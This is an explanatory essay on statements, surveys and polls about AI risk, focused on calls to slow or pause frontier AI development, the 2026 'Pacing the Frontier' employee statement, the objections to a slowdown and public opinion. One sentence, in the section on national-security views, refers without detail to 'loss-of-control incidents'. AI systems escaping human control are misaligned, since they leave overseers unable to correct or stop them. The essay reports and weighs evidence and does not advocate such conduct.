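Researchers have also expressed their views by signing public statements. A survey counts the people who were asked or who answered, and records disagreement, whereas a statement records only agreement. Suppose 500 chemists sign a letter calling for a ban on a pesticide. If the organisers wrote to 600 chemists, a large majority of those asked support the ban. If they wrote to 50,000, only 1% signed, and the others may disagree, have no opinion or not have opened the email.

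Signatories also have to accept the wording as it stands, so a chemist who would prefer a tax to a ban misrepresents her view whether or not she signs. Those who sign may have different reasons. One may fear for bees, another for farm workers, and a third may want to support a colleague who organised the letter.

The best-known statement on AI risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It says that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gives no probability of extinction, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is one in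 two. It also makes no proposal about the pace of AI development, so the three executives did not contradict it when they went on building more capable models.

Pollsters have since used the same sentence as a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. The original list of signatures can't show how many people disagreed, because it included only those who agreed.

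The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, went much further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would apply only to superintelligence, not to today's chatbots and medical tools. Signatories could also disagree widely about how long it would last, since one might expect scientists to agree on a safe method within five years and another might expect them never to agree. Hinton and Bengio signed, but so did people with no expertise in AI, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what researchers think.

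### What the company employees asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, employees of AI companies ask the US government to back international work on the technology and the rules that countries would need in order to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They argue that once companies automate AI research, AI could advance faster than people's understanding of it, so society may need the option to buy time.

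The employees who signed the request ask for the means to slow AI development, but they don't say when to use them or whether anyone should use them now. Some coverage blurs this distinction. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a framework that could slow development if risks outpace human oversight, which is close, but the employees specified no such condition. Anthropic asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* shortens in its subheading to "Anthropic discusses a pause".

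An AI company might sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if two competing companies both race, 8% if only one does and 4% if neither does. A company that slows down alone loses customers and reduces the risk by only two points. If both slow down, neither loses customers to the other and the risk falls by six points. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly describe their situation this way and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd".

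By late July 2026, 1,171 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, Shengjia Zhao. Their share of company staff is hard to estimate because the statement gives no headcounts and doesn't make clear who was eligible. Some signatories are listed under Google or Meta, where most employees don't build frontier models. As an illustration, the signatories would be about 12% of a group of 10,000 or 4% of a group of 30,000. Even with the right denominator, we wouldn't know how many of the others had seen the statement and rejected it. A chief executive's signature may also have made it safer for employees to sign, or harder for them to refuse.

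Signatories gave a range of reasons in their published comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement makes it widely known that companies may need ways to coordinate. He would like them to start designing these voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who isn't American, called an effort supported by the United States "existential" for the free world's liberties and everyone's prosperity. Only 76 of the 1,171 signatories left a comment, so it is unclear how many agree with Gao that AI should slow down now and how many only want the option to slow it down.

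After the employees' statement, some of the executives went further. In September 2026, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to the Ukrainian news report *Звідусіль лунають заклики сповільнити розвиток ШІ, але наскільки це можливо* (24 Канал). The report adds that the only concrete step Anthropic and OpenAI had taken so far was to let independent observers check their safety work.

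### The case against slowing down

The most common objection concerns China. Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. This is a strong argument against the United States slowing down while China does not, but it is weaker against the employees' request for an international effort, which they made because no country will slow down alone. Amodei's answer is tighter controls on exports of advanced American chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up during a slowdown.

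The objection then becomes that countries won't reach an agreement or won't keep to it. One expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that it could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Training runs are harder to inspect for than missile silos because they look much like any other use of a data centre. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the proposals a "Cold War tactic", so there is suspicion on both sides. China also promotes open models, which anyone can download and modify and their developers can't take back.

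Not everyone who works on national security thinks the United States must race to develop AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked practitioners how high the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be before they stopped pushing to maintain American leadership. In the resulting report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the actual chance at or above their own threshold. The survey closed before the summer's loss-of-control incidents, which its lead author thinks would have influenced the answers.

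Another objection is that a slowdown delays benefits. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, made this argument in 2023 against a proposed six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, citing uses in education and health care. If AI would speed up the discovery of a cancer drug, for example, delaying AI by a year would also delay the drug, and patients it would have saved in that year would die. Supporters of a slowdown can accept this and still argue that extinction would be worse, because it is permanent and a slowdown only postpones the benefits. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

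Some experts see little reason to slow down because they doubt the danger itself. Yann LeCun puts the risk of extinction at 0%, so he has no reason to accept a slowdown to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology" implies that societies can adapt without slowing it down. These researchers need not oppose safety research, but if they are right about the danger, a slowdown has large downsides and almost no benefit.

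Some critics question the executives' motives rather than their argument. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, says people should stop pretending that the wish to slow down is purely altruistic. 24 Канал reports that investors accuse Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, of trying to use regulation to protect its position. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called Amodei's essay a story for Anthropic's share sale. Companies could also face enormous liability if their systems carried out a large cyberattack, which gives them a selfish reason to want more time. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks whether the proposal is a safety measure or a "strategic retreat".

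These motives are plausible, and they are a good reason to check who would benefit from any particular rule. But a company can profit from a measure that is also necessary, as seat belt makers did. Most of the researchers in ESPAI have no frontier company to protect, so their answers are better evidence of what the field wants than the executives' statements. They were evenly split on the pace of AI development.

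### Public opinion

The public is more worried about AI than the experts are. In Pew Research Center (2025), which surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024, 56% of American AI experts but only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of American adults said that AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The 64% is hard to compare with the 34% of researchers in ESPAI who preferred slower progress, because AP-NORC asked people to judge the present speed, ESPAI asked which future speed would make them most hopeful, and the polls were 21 months apart. Pew's question is about effects, not speed, but it is the fairer comparison because experts and the public answered the same question at nearly the same time.

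Public First polled more than 2,000 members of the public in each of six Western countries for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Between 45% and 51% agreed that AI is already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while between 31% and 40% wanted them to continue for the sake of major benefits. The highest figure for a pause was 51%, in the United Kingdom, although Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* says that a majority wants one. The question didn't offer slower development as an option, so people who wanted that had to choose pausing, continuing or neither. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, yet nearly half also said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead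 meant taking risks.
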